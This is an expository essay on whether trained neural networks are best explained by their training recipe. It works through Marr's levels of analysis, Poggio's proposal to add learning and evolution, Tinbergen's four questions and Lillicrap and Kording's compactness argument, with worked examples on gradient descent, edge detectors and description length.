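# Explaining neural networks by how they were trained: learning as a level of analysis

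## Marr's three levels and the ingredients of a trained network

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Programmers write a short procedure that gives the weights random starting values and then adjusts them, example by example, until the network performs some task well. Networks made this way label photographs, play games and write prose. Even the people who trained them are usually unclear about how they do it.

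A mechanistic explanation names the parts inside a trained network and describes how they interact to produce its behaviour. A genetic explanation ("genetic" here refers to origins, not genes) accounts for a property of the network by the process that produced it: what the training rewarded, which examples it used, and how it changed the weights. People often conflate the two. The standard tool for separating questions of this sort is Marr's three levels, which come from research on vision.

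### The cash register

In *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) argued that understanding a machine that processes information requires understanding it at three levels. The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The level of representation and algorithm concerns how the machine represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other. The level of implementation concerns the physical device that carries out the steps.

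Marr's example is a supermarket cash register, which computes addition. He explains why it adds rather than multiplies by appealing to rules that every shopper takes for granted. Buying nothing costs nothing, and adding nothing to a basket leaves the bill unchanged. The order of the goods doesn't affect the total. Two piles paid for separately cost the same as one big pile. Returning an item for a refund cancels its price. Multiplication breaks the first rule, since a single free item would bring the whole bill to zero, and Marr holds that the rules taken together leave addition as the only candidate. He makes this argument without referring to how the register represents numbers or to its hardware.

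At the level of the algorithm, most registers use Arabic numerals, start with the right-hand column and carry when a column exceeds nine. A register could use binary instead. Arabic numerals make powers of ten easy to recognise and powers of two hard, and binary numerals do the opposite. The implementation can vary too, since a child adding on paper may use the same carrying procedure that a till performs with transistors. Marr also mentions a machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from a wooden construction set, which plays noughts and crosses by the standard unbeatable method.

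The levels constrain one another only loosely. Someone with a complete wiring diagram of the register could predict every total it prints and still not know why shops add prices. Some facts belong mainly to one level. For example, the afterimage from looking at a light bulb is explained mainly by the eye's physical machinery. Marr thought that researchers had neglected the computational level most, and he compared studying perception only through neurons to studying bird flight only through feathers, without aerodynamics.

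The scheme came out of conversations between Marr and the physicist Tomaso Poggio in 1976. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) recalls that an earlier paper on fly vision had distinguished circuits, algorithms and behaviour, and that Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. Poggio has since proposed adding learning and evolution to the list. Their omission hardly matters for a cash register, because engineers designed it and chose its parts for their own reasons. No one designs the inner workings of a trained network in this way.

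### What goes into a training run

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list the ingredients of a neural network as architecture, data, objective and learning rule. They count the random starting weights as part of the learning rule. For example, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a network that labels images. A variant of this network won a well-known contest in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

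| Ingredient | Meaning | In the image network |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The fixed pattern of units, layers and connections whose weights training adjusts | 650,000 units in eight layers, with 60 million weights |
| Data | The examples | 1.2 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels |
| Objective | The quantity that training pushes up or down | The average log-probability that the network gives to the correct label, pushed up |
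| Learning rule | The procedure that changes the weights in response to data | Gradient descent on 128 images at a time |
| Seed | The number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data | Starting weights scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01 |

Researchers also call the objective the loss or the cost when training lowers it. The training code is the program that states the architecture, objective and learning rule. The training recipe consists of the code, the data and their order, the settings and the seed. This recipe took five to six days to run on two graphics cards.

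The core of the learning rule fits on one line:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights together, t counts the steps, and L is the objective, taken as an error to reduce. The gradient, ∇L, is a list with one slope for each weight, which is the rate at which the error would rise if that weight grew slightly while the others stayed the same. The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and the minus sign makes the weights move in the direction that lowers the error.

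Suppose a network has a single weight w and its error is L = (w − 3)², which is zero when w is 3. The slope of the error is 2(w − 3). If w starts at 0, the error is 9 and the slope is −6. With η = 0.1, the new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6, and the error drops to 5.76. The next two steps bring the weight to 1.08 and then 1.464, with each step removing a fifth of the remaining distance to 3. The settings matter even in this simple case. With η = 1, the weight would move to 6 on the first step, return to 0 on the second, and keep alternating between the two.

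In this example, every starting point leads to the same place if the steps are small, but this is not true in general. The objective L = (w² − 9)², for instance, is zero at both 3 and −3. With small steps, a weight that starts at 1 ends at 3, and one that starts at −1 ends at −3. Both results minimize the objective, and they differ only because of the starting value. In a large network, the seed sets millions of these starting values.

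In practice, the image network's learning rule estimated the slope from batches of 128 photographs instead of computing it over all 1.2 million, so one pass through the data took about 9,400 steps. The method is called *stochastic* gradient descent because the batches are sampled at random. The rule also carried part of each step over into the next and shrank all the weights slightly at each step.

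Language models, the networks behind chatbots, are first trained on a different objective, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the weights so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how the network starts with random weights and predicts no better than chance, then after billions of small corrections can continue almost any passage fluently. Developers then usually train the model on a second objective. People rank its answers, another network learns to predict the rankings, and the model is trained to give answers with a higher predicted ranking. A chatbot trained this way has at least two objectives, so the phrase "the objective of a language model" can be ambiguous.

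Simon and colleagues point out that a researcher can record every weight and gradient at every training step. Nothing is concealed, so the obstacle to a theory is complexity. However, in *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?*, Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) explain to neuroscientists who use such networks as models of the brain that the researcher specifies the architecture, learning rule and cost function but gives up control over the fine structure of the computation, which emerges during training.

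### Features and circuits

We can partly understand what training produces. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents with a single unit or with a direction, which is a weighted combination of units in one layer. A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them, which together carry out an identifiable computation. Activity in an earlier unit excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found units in an image network that respond to curved lines at a particular angle, and traced the weights leading into them. Between an early, crude curve detector and a later, better one with the same orientation, they found strong positive weights arranged in the shape of the curve. They then set weights by hand on the same plan and got units that behaved much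 like the originals, which is good evidence that they had understood the mechanism.

Other units are harder to explain this way. One unit in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which share no property that would explain the response. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies such units, as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. It acknowledges that most work so far covers only fragments of a network. Researchers also have not agreed on a formal definition of a mechanism.

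### Two questions about an edge detector

The first layer of the 2012 image network has 96 filters. Each takes input from a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights. These weights start at random values. By the end of training, many filters in networks of this kind have become edge detectors, which respond strongly where a light area meets a dark one at a certain angle.

A complete explanation of how an edge detector works doesn't need to mention training. A very small detector might read a row of four pixels with the weights −1, −1, +1, +1. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by its weight, adds up the results and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. An evenly lit row (5, 5, 5, 5) gives zero, and a row that goes from dark to light (0, 0, 5, 5) gives 10. A row that goes from light to dark (5, 5, 0, 0) sums to −10, so the output is zero, and detecting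 that edge would take a second filter with the signs reversed.

The weights can't explain why a network has edge detectors, because the weights are what needs explaining. Marr made a similar point about the eye. The wiring of the retina accounts for how its cells behave, but explaining why each cell responds to a circular patch of the visual field requires a theory of what the cells are for. Marr was asking what makes a computation appropriate to a task, whereas a genetic explanation identifies what put the property there. A property's usefulness explains its origin only to the extent that training produces what is useful, and that has to be shown case by case.

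The training objective can explain at most part of why networks learn edge detectors, although edges do help in telling a dog from a car. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) observe in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that first-layer filters for edges and patches of colour appear with different sets of photographs and very different objectives, including some that use no labels. These filters are so common that practitioners who find anything else suspect a bug. Because the filters persist when the objective changes, the explanation probably lies in something the training recipes share. The first candidate is their use of natural photographs, since edge detectors have been derived from the statistics of such images.

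Higher layers depend more on the task. Yosinski and colleagues split the 1,000 image classes at random into two halves and trained a network on each. They then copied the lowest layers of one network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the other half of the classes. The first two layers served the new task almost as well as layers trained for it. The third did slightly worse, and the fourth to seventh clearly worse. Part of the loss arose because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other, and the new upper layers could not relearn that fit. Copying a network's own middle layers and retraining the rest on the *same* classes therefore also hurt performance. In the sixth and seventh layers, however, the difference between the tasks was the main cause of the loss. The right genetic explanation can therefore differ between layers of the same network.

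### The objective and the function learned

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) explicitly treats next-token prediction, the training objective, as a language model's computational level, the top level in Marr's scheme, for a practical reason. Much about a language model is obscure, but people wrote down its training objective, so an analyst can start from something well understood and reason towards the model's behaviour.

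A training objective scores a network's outputs, whereas a computational theory describes the function the network computes. Suppose someone trains a network to work as a cash register, using the error in the total as the objective and receipts that list one or two items. A network that adds all the prices would score perfectly, but so would one that adds only the two highest. Given a receipt for 3, 4 and 5, the first would print 12 and the second 9. The objective specifies only what was rewarded on the training examples, so someone still has to find out which function the network computes.

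Large networks leave a lot of room for this. Picking one label out of 1,000 conveys about 10 bits of information, so the 1.2 million photographs put roughly 12 million bits of constraint on the image network's 60 million weights. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that this was too little to prevent overfitting, which is success on the training images that does not carry over to new ones. The team had to add countermeasures, such as switching off half the units in some layers at random during training, and the network's first guess was still wrong for 37.5% of the images in one test set. Because the data leave the function underdetermined, what a network learns also depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a recipe to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Saxe and colleagues cite a comparison in which networks trained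 to label objects confused dogs with guitars, which people and even monkeys told apart easily. The networks had been trained to name the object but had learned a different function that often gave the same answer.

Part of the disagreement is over whether the levels describe the learning process or the trained network. In one example, Hamrick and Mohamed's *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) analyses a network that learns to play games, with reward maximisation at the top level, the learning algorithm in the middle, and the architecture and software at the bottom. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, reply that this analyses the learning process and does not cover what the trained network represents or which algorithm it runs. They are right, and the computer scientist Keith Nishihara had already suggested a solution in a remark that Poggio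 printed: learning has its own computational, algorithmic and mechanical levels, separate from those of the skill it produces. The objective belongs to the levels of learning, and placing it among those of the skill as well assumes that training succeeded in every respect.

The same assumption underlies the common claim that language models are "just next-token predictors". *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) objects that using a task to engineer a system does not make the system reducible to that task. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* compares the claim to saying that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings, and adds that a model's architecture, objective, size and data often cannot settle what it can do. Developers can also extend what a model can do without changing its training objective. For example, *Six misconceptions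 about large language models* (2026) mentions GeneGPT, which connects a language model to online genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

The objective is still informative. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. Simply counting 30 letters is about as hard as counting 29, but 30 is the more common number in writing, which makes it an easier answer for a network trained to predict text. The experimenters had predicted a gap in this direction from the objective alone. The objective did not reveal the size of the gap or the procedure GPT-4 was using instead of counting.

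## The proposal to add learning and evolution to the levels

In 2012 Poggio wanted to connect Marr's levels more closely and add new ones. He already favored closer connections before he worked with Marr. In a 1976 paper on the fly's visual system, he and Werner Reichardt had argued that researchers must study a nervous system at all its levels simultaneously, because knowing what the animal does helps an experimenter ask the right questions about its cells. Poggio recalls that this point almost disappeared when he and Marr wrote their paper on the levels. Marr's book *Vision* instead stressed how loosely the levels constrain one another.

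The longer list was meant to correct what Poggio calls a surprising omission. *Vision* covers the computations and representations that brains use, but not how an animal learns them or how its species evolved them. Marr had worked on learning himself in papers on memory between 1969 and 1971, and Poggio is sure that Marr would have corrected the omission if he had lived longer. The revised list has five levels, from top to bottom: evolution, learning and development, computation, algorithms, and hardware, which includes the brain's "wetware".

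### What the learning level was supposed to explain

Poggio's main argument comes from engineering. Someone who knows how to train a machine to recognise objects can build one without knowing which algorithm it will end up using. Likewise, someone who knew how to evolve learning machines would not need to understand how they learn. Poggio suggests that a description of the learning algorithm and its prior assumptions may be "deeper and more useful" than a description of what the learner ends up with, but he says little about why it would be deeper. One possible reason is that a single learning algorithm can produce many different skills. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording later gave another reason, that training code is short enough for a person to grasp. Blake Richards and colleagues built a research programme for neuroscience around objectives, learning rules and architectures.

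The argument from engineering is weaker than it seems, because someone who can reliably make a thing knows which ingredients matter but may not know how it works. Bakers raised dough for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. Poggio partly agrees, reporting that some researchers consider an understanding of learning a perfectly adequate explanation but adding that full understanding requires all the levels.

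Poggio's own example shows how much the levels depend on one another. He asks why the visual cortex processes images in a series of stages. By his estimate, a single object can produce at least 10⁸ distinguishable images: over 10³ from shifting its position, over 10³ from turning it in depth, and over 10 each from rotating it in the image plane and changing its size. People can tell apart perhaps 10² to 10³ types of dog, so most of the variety in images comes from viewpoint. A learner that already had a representation unaffected by viewpoint could learn to identify a face from about one example instead of about 10⁸. Poggio argues that the stages of the visual cortex exist because a developing brain has to learn such a representation. This genetic explanation can be tested, because it predicts that the tuning of visual neurons should depend on the transformations the animal saw during development.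 But it starts from a claim about what the visual system is for, which belongs to Marr's computational level.

Deep networks had no place in this programme. Poggio thought they were "likely to be just a distraction", and cited Marr's 1975 complaint that neural net theory left open which functions to implement and why. He wrote this in May 2012, a few months before the image network won its contest. The complaint is hard to reconcile with his argument from engineering, which allows a builder to leave that question open.

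### Poggio's later views

Poggio has not always included learning among the levels. In *From Marr's Vision to the Problem of Human Intelligence*, a preface to a Chinese translation of *Vision*, Poggio (2021) names only the three original levels and doubts that the framework strictly applies to the brain. He still quotes Marr against neural net theory, but now thinks Marr perhaps exaggerated.

By 2026 Poggio had changed his mind about neural networks. In a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 229 Tomaso Poggio* (2026), he called learning "the door to intelligence" and said he had been wrong to be sceptical. He had avoided backpropagation, the standard way of calculating the gradient in a network with many layers, because he did not believe that neurons could carry it out. He still thinks his doubt about neurons was reasonable, but it was no reason to avoid the method in machines. In *Thirty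 Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning*, Poggio (2026) now describes deep learning as a natural phenomenon that needs to be explained.

Poggio favours an explanation called sparse compositionality. To approximate an arbitrary function of d variables with an error of ε, a network may need on the order of (1/ε)^d adjustable numbers. For an image of 1,000 pixels and an error of 10%, that is 10^1000, far more than the number of protons in the universe. But some functions are built from simpler ones. For example, a function of eight variables might consist of seven functions with two inputs each, where four combine the variables in pairs, two combine the results, and one produces the output. At an error of 10%, each of the seven needs about 10² numbers, for a total of roughly 700 if we ignore how errors build up. An arbitrary function of eight variables might need 10⁸. According to Poggio's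 theorem, every function a computer can compute in a reasonable time breaks down in this way into functions of a few variables.

This helps to explain why networks with many layers can learn useful functions, but it does not identify which function a particular network has learned. Poggio also notes that any one function has many such decompositions, so knowing a network's function would not be enough to infer its intermediate steps.

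When the interviewer asked where a principle like this belongs among the levels, Poggio said it probably belongs in the theory of learning. He expects it to apply beyond machines. In *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, Poggio and Gabrieli (2026) argue that because evolution produced one kind of intelligence and engineers another, the two probably share principles. This is a reasonable hypothesis to pursue, but their success at similar tasks is weak evidence that they succeed for the same reason.

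### Nishihara's and Leibo's objections

Poggio printed two objections at the end of his 2012 paper. One was Keith Nishihara's remark that learning has three levels of its own. This applies easily to the image network, whose training has a goal (fewer labelling errors), a procedure (stochastic gradient descent) and hardware (graphics cards). The trained network also has a goal, a procedure and hardware when it labels a photograph.

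Nishihara is right that this leaves no reason to put learning *above* computation, but his diagram places learning next to vision as though they were two separate skills, when learning produces the visual skill. Marshall (2014), in *Beyond different levels*, comes closer by suggesting that psychology treat development as the process that relates the levels to one another.

Joel Leibo asked how the two levels Poggio had added differed from each other. If evolution is one learning algorithm among others, then "evolution" and "learning" are rival answers to a question at the algorithmic level. He also could not see how anyone could completely describe a complex system at either level.

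Mathematics gives Leibo some support on evolution. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) cites a proof that one model of reinforcement learning, which is learning from reward, turns into the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory when time is continuous:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

In biology, xᵢ is the share of variant i in a population, fᵢ is its fitness and f̄ is the average fitness, so variants fitter than average become more common. In the learning model, xᵢ is the probability of choosing an action and fᵢ is the reward it brings. *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (2021) goes further and describes all deep learning as two nested evolutionary algorithms, in which an outer loop tries different settings and an inner loop adjusts the weights. The inner loop fits this description poorly, because natural selection tries variants and keeps those that do well, whereas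 gradient descent calculates which way to move each weight before moving it.

In 2026, the host of Brain Inspired asked Poggio whether evolution is just very slow learning. Poggio mentioned the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who has analysed evolution as a learning process. He then suggested that learning searches within one set of possible solutions, such as the functions that a given architecture can compute, while evolution may supply the sets themselves by producing new architectures and new ways of learning. The two processes would then differ in what they change, even if they obeyed the same equation.

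Leibo's doubt about complete descriptions is harder to answer. Each of Marr's levels describes the machine as it is now. Saying that the cash register adds is a description of this kind, but saying that engineers trained the image network on 1.2 million photographs describes its past. Two networks with identical weights compute the same function by the same steps, even if one was trained and someone typed in the other's weights by hand. Olah and colleagues' hand-set curve detectors are a small example of this.

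So learning is not a level in Marr's sense, but it can still explain things. Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, points out that an explanation answers a why-question about a particular phenomenon, not about a whole system. On this view, Leibo asks for something that no explanation has to provide. Poggio conceded that his friends' arguments were logically compelling, but defended his list as a record of what scientists now count as understanding.

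### From two questions to four

Biologists already had a way to separate such questions. Ernst Mayr distinguished proximate questions, about how the parts of an organism work, from ultimate questions, about why organisms are the way they are. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, expanded this into four questions. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, classifies two as proximate and two as evolutionary, the term Mayr later preferred to "ultimate". All four can be asked about an edge detector in the image network.

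| Question | Kind | Answer for the edge detector |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: how does it work? | Proximate | Negative weights on one side of a line and positive weights on the other make it respond to a step in brightness |
| Development: how did it arise in this individual? | Proximate | Gradient descent adjusted random starting weights, batch by batch, on natural photographs |
| Function: what is it good for? | Evolutionary | Edges help later layers to tell objects apart |
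| Evolution: how did it arise over generations? | Evolutionary | Designers kept using small filters that scan the whole image, an arrangement inspired by the visual cortex |

These answers are compatible, but each needs different evidence. A researcher can check the mechanism by calculating the filter's response, the development by retraining the network on different pictures, and the function by removing the filter and counting the extra errors. The evolutionary answer requires a history of network designs.

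The scheme also shows the problem with Poggio's list, which combines three levels that belong to one question with two that belong to others. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020) places all three of Marr's levels inside the mechanism question. Even the computational level need only specify what a system computes, not how that helped anything survive. Mayr's distinction also separates the two levels that Poggio added, because learning within a lifetime is proximate and evolution is ultimate. A genetic explanation, as defined earlier, can draw on either kind of cause.

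These two levels do not fit neural networks perfectly. In animals, selection over many generations links what a trait is good for to why it exists. In a network, gradient descent can make that link within a single training run, because it changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the error. Training therefore resembles development in some ways and selection in others, and the machine learning researcher Naomi Saphra compares it to evolution.

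### What animals inherit

Animal behaviour is hard to explain without evolution. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most of it comes from the genome and not from clever learning algorithms. He mentions a network that needed over 10⁷ labelled examples, and roughly estimates that a child would have to ask a question every second for a year to get as many. Animals manage with far less experience. Colts walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. The clearest evidence comes from deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

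Zador sees inheritance and learning as working together. Young rats form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, using cells that each become active in a particular place. The tendency to form these maps is innate, but their content depends on where the rat has been. Zador also expects the balance between innate and learned behavior to vary with the environment. All else being equal, a species that performs at 98% of its adult level at birth will outcompete one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If conditions change within a lifetime, a species that learns more may do better in the end.

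Zador warns that "learning" means something different for artificial networks, where it covers any process that extracts structure from data and stores it in the weights. Comparing a training run to a childhood is misleading, because a network that starts with random weights has to acquire through training both what an animal would learn and what it would inherit through evolution.

### A genome for an artificial network

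Inherited abilities have to fit in the genome. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate that a complete table of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* would take about 9 × 10⁴ bits, which fits easily into its genome of about 2 × 10⁸ bits. The connections of the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, but the human genome holds only around 10⁹, so it must contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections. A rule as simple as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can specify a grid of any size. The researchers asked whether compact rules could also produce a network that is good at a task before it has any experience.

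They used a small "g-network" (for genome) to generate the weights of a larger "p-network" (for phenotype, the organism that a genome produces). In the version for handwritten digits, every unit of the p-network has a label of ten binary digits. The g-network takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Training alternates between the two networks. The p-network trains briefly on its task, the g-network learns to reproduce the resulting weights as well as its small size allows, and these approximate weights become the p-network's next starting point. The team repeated this cycle 500 times. The quantity to minimize is

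J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

where E₀(G) is the p-network's error before any training of its own, H(G) is the complexity of the genome, and γ sets the balance between them. In practice the team fixed the size of the g-network and minimized the error.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after full training without compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
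| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on these tasks. At 322-fold compression, 1,973 numbers replaced 636,010. When the team shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the weights' arrangement mattered, not just their typical size. On the video game BeamRider, initial performance stayed nearly perfect up to about 3,500-fold compression.

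Compression also acted as an inductive bias, changing what the networks learned. The main patterns in the digit network's first layer looked like filters for individual digits without compression, but more like Gabor filters with it. Gabor filters are striped patches that respond to edges at a given angle. The digits and the task were the same, so the compression procedure must account for the difference. Similarly, when a simulated cheetah was rewarded for moving forward, ordinary training often produced agents that tumbled on their heads or slid on their backs, while agents that started from compressed weights ran normally.

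The benefits had limits. A g-network trained on digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothing, and compressed networks on CIFAR-10 had a head start but learned no faster afterwards. In transfer from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers, inheriting the first two layers helped, but inheriting only the last two did harm. This agrees with Yosinski and colleagues' finding that lower layers are more general.

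The experiment differs greatly from real evolution, as Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge. Gradient descent trains both networks, and the g-network copies weights that the p-network acquired during its "lifetime". Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance, which is not how genomes work. The results show that very short descriptions of capable networks exist, but they don't show whether natural selection could find them.

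### How designers select recipes

The image network had no genome, so the closest thing to its evolution is the history of the methods used to build and train it. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (Kaznatcheev and Kording, 2022) treats each year's papers at the main machine learning conferences as a generation. The methods vary, later papers inherit them from earlier ones, and some spread while others die out. For example, the rule "output the sum, or zero if it is negative", which the small edge detector in the previous section uses, has spread, while an S-shaped function called tanh has become less common.

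On this account, a network draws information from both its training data and the field's record of what has worked. The record matters because, by the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning algorithm beats the others across all possible problems. A recipe that does well on photographs must have a bias that suits them, and Kaznatcheev and Kording argue that this bias came from years of selection.

An obvious difference is that mutations are random, while researchers' changes are guided by ideas. Kaznatcheev and Kording reply that even in biology random mutations need not have random effects, because the parts of a growing body adjust to one another. Blood vessels, for instance, grow in response to signals from cells that need oxygen, so the genome does not have to specify each vessel. Software can provide the same flexibility. In 2002 Kording had to write one piece of code for the objective and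 another for its gradient, and any mismatch was likely to ruin the model. Twenty years later Kaznatcheev could write only the objective and let a program derive the gradient, which made new objectives much easier to try.

The reply explains why innovation sped up, but it doesn't remove the difference. The team behind the image network, for instance, switched off units at random to counter overfitting. We need their reasons as well as the method's later success to explain that part of the recipe.

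Kaznatcheev and Kording admit that their account is qualitative. They have not identified what plays the role of genes, or settled whether the units of selection are papers or the scientists who write them. Selection can also mislead researchers who explain networks by their training. If they study only the well-known recipes, they may credit gradient descent with successes that are partly due to people having tried and dropped many others. Kaznatcheev and Kording suggest looking at the papers that conferences rejected, a record of failures that biologists rarely have.

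## The argument that only the training process can be stated briefly

However a recipe came about, a researcher who has both the recipe and the trained network can choose which of them to study. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, recommend the recipe, or at least the part of it that people wrote. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Understanding a system in any meaningful way requires a compact description of it.
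2. The training code is compact. Fewer than 100 lines define a network that can learn to recognise objects.
3. The trained network is not compact. It has millions of weights, and what they store comes from a complicated world that does not compress.
4. Shorter approximations of the network tend to perform badly, so they don't get round the problem.
5. At least for now, then, we understand such networks best through the rules by which they develop and learn.

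### Noughts and crosses, Go and balloons

They base the claim that understanding requires compactness on their experience as engineers. When a description is compact, they can vary the ideas in it and apply them to new problems. They don't present this as a law, and they allow that people or other intelligent beings might learn to reason about systems that have no compact description.

Lillicrap and Kording illustrate compressibility with two games. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Go has no known short rule for judging a position at a glance. They estimate that there are about 10^1600 reasonably probable games of Go (800 moves with 100 options each), so knowledge that excludes half of them still leaves 5 × 10^1599. They also expect the rules of good play to have a long tail, so that however many a player has learned, the rest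 still hold a lot of information about how to improve. Writers of Go manuals have long tried to condense the game, largely without success.

The failure of the manuals is better evidence than the number of possible games. In Nim, where players take objects from heaps, the number of possible games grows without limit as the heaps get bigger, but a short rule in binary arithmetic wins every winnable position.

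Their example of knowledge about the world is balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. No general principle would let someone work these facts out. People know roughly 30,000 categories of object and probably a good deal about each, plus more than a megabyte of information about their own language.

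Lillicrap and Kording also cite work on distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a larger one. Engineers could not easily shrink networks trained on the 2012 contest's photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. That is 600 times fewer than the image network's 60 million, but still too many for anyone to interpret. The limit they reached reflects the methods of 2019, and the true minimum may be much lower.

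Lillicrap and Kording therefore divide a theory of a network into principles and data. The principles are the architecture, objective, learning rule and optimisation method, which fit into a few equations. Everything else comes from the data, which can be conveyed only by sharing the data themselves. Many neuroscientists hope for an intermediate description, like the temperature and pressure that summarise a gas without listing its atoms. They reply that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. Artificial networks are a mixed case. The image network applies each of its 96 first-layer filters across the whole photograph, so describing one filter describes thousands of units.

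They concede that someone may one day find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks, but they say it should let a programmer write a powerful network directly, without training it. Olah and colleagues' hand-set curve detectors meet this standard for a small fragment of a network. Researchers have also derived the whole algorithm of some very small networks, but nobody has written a large language model by hand.

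### How long the recipe is

Information theory can make the argument more exact. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. Training is itself a computation, so one way to print a network's weights is to rerun the training. This gives a bound:

K(weights) ≤ |code| + K(data) + |seed| + c

The vertical bars stand for length in bits, and the constant c covers the fixed length of whatever is needed to run the code. The bound assumes that the run is exactly repeatable, down to the rounding of every sum. The constant matters in practice, because 100 lines of code are enough only when they can call far longer software libraries.

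A small open language model might have 8 billion weights of 16 bits each and 15 trillion tokens of training data.

| Part | Size in bits | Size in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 64 | 8 |
| Training code, at 1,000 lines of 50 characters | 4 × 10⁵ | 50 kB |
| Weights | 1.28 × 10¹¹ | 16 GB |
| Data, at 1 bit per token | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 1.9 TB |
| Data, at 17 bits per token (enough to pick one out of 131,072) | 2.55 × 10¹⁴ | 32 TB |

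Even at one bit per token, the data take up about 117 times as much space as the weights. The recipe would be the shorter description only if compression brought the average token below a hundredth of a bit. The training code is short, but because the recipe must also include the data, copying the file of weights gives a much better bound for a model like this than rerunning the training.

The code alone doesn't determine a network, since the same code and seed would produce different weights from German novels than from records of chess games. Lillicrap and Kording accept this when they separate principles from data. But their main comparison, between 100 lines of code and millions of weights, doesn't count the data alongside the code, even though the weights depend on both. A fair comparison would be between the weights and the code, data and seed together, or between the code and whatever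 all the networks it can produce have in common.

The comparison comes out differently for someone who already has part of the data. Given the photographs, the rest of the image network's recipe is about 160 times shorter than its weights, because the labels take only about 12 million bits while the weights take 1.92 billion, at 32 bits each.

Lillicrap and Kording suggest looking for a proof that nobody can understand a network trained on a complex task, but such a proof is unlikely to come from showing that the network has no short description. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which says that for any given system of axioms there is a constant L such that no one can prove within the system that any particular string's Kolmogorov complexity exceeds L. This constant is often no more than a few thousand bits.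 So although nearly all long strings are close to incompressible, no one can prove that a particular network's weights take even a megabyte to describe.

### Sending a network without sending its weights

The bound has a practical counterpart called prequential coding, which Blier and Ollivier (2018) explain with an example in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. Alice and Bob have the same images, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. They agree in advance on the training code and the seed.

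Alice sends the first few labels without compression. With ten classes, each takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Alice and Bob then each train a network on those labels, and because they use the same code and seed, they get identical networks. The network assigns a probability p to the correct label of each new image, and a standard code can send that label in −log₂ p bits. A label with a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit and one with a probability of 0.99 takes about 0.015 bits, but if the network is confidently wrong and gives the correct label a probability of 0.01, sending it takes 6.6 bits. After each block of labels, Alice and Bob retrain on all the labels sent so far. At the end, Bob has all the labels and can train the final network himself, so Alice doesn't need to send its weights.

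| What Alice sends | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, without using a network | 199,000 bits | 166,000 bits |
| The 32-bit weights of a comparable network | Over 8.6 million bits | Over 428 million bits |
| Labels by prequential coding | 4,100 bits | 45,300 bits |

The networks in the last row classified 99.5% and 93.3% of new images correctly. So someone who has the CIFAR-10 photographs and the code needs less than 6 kilobytes of further information to reconstruct a good image recogniser exactly.

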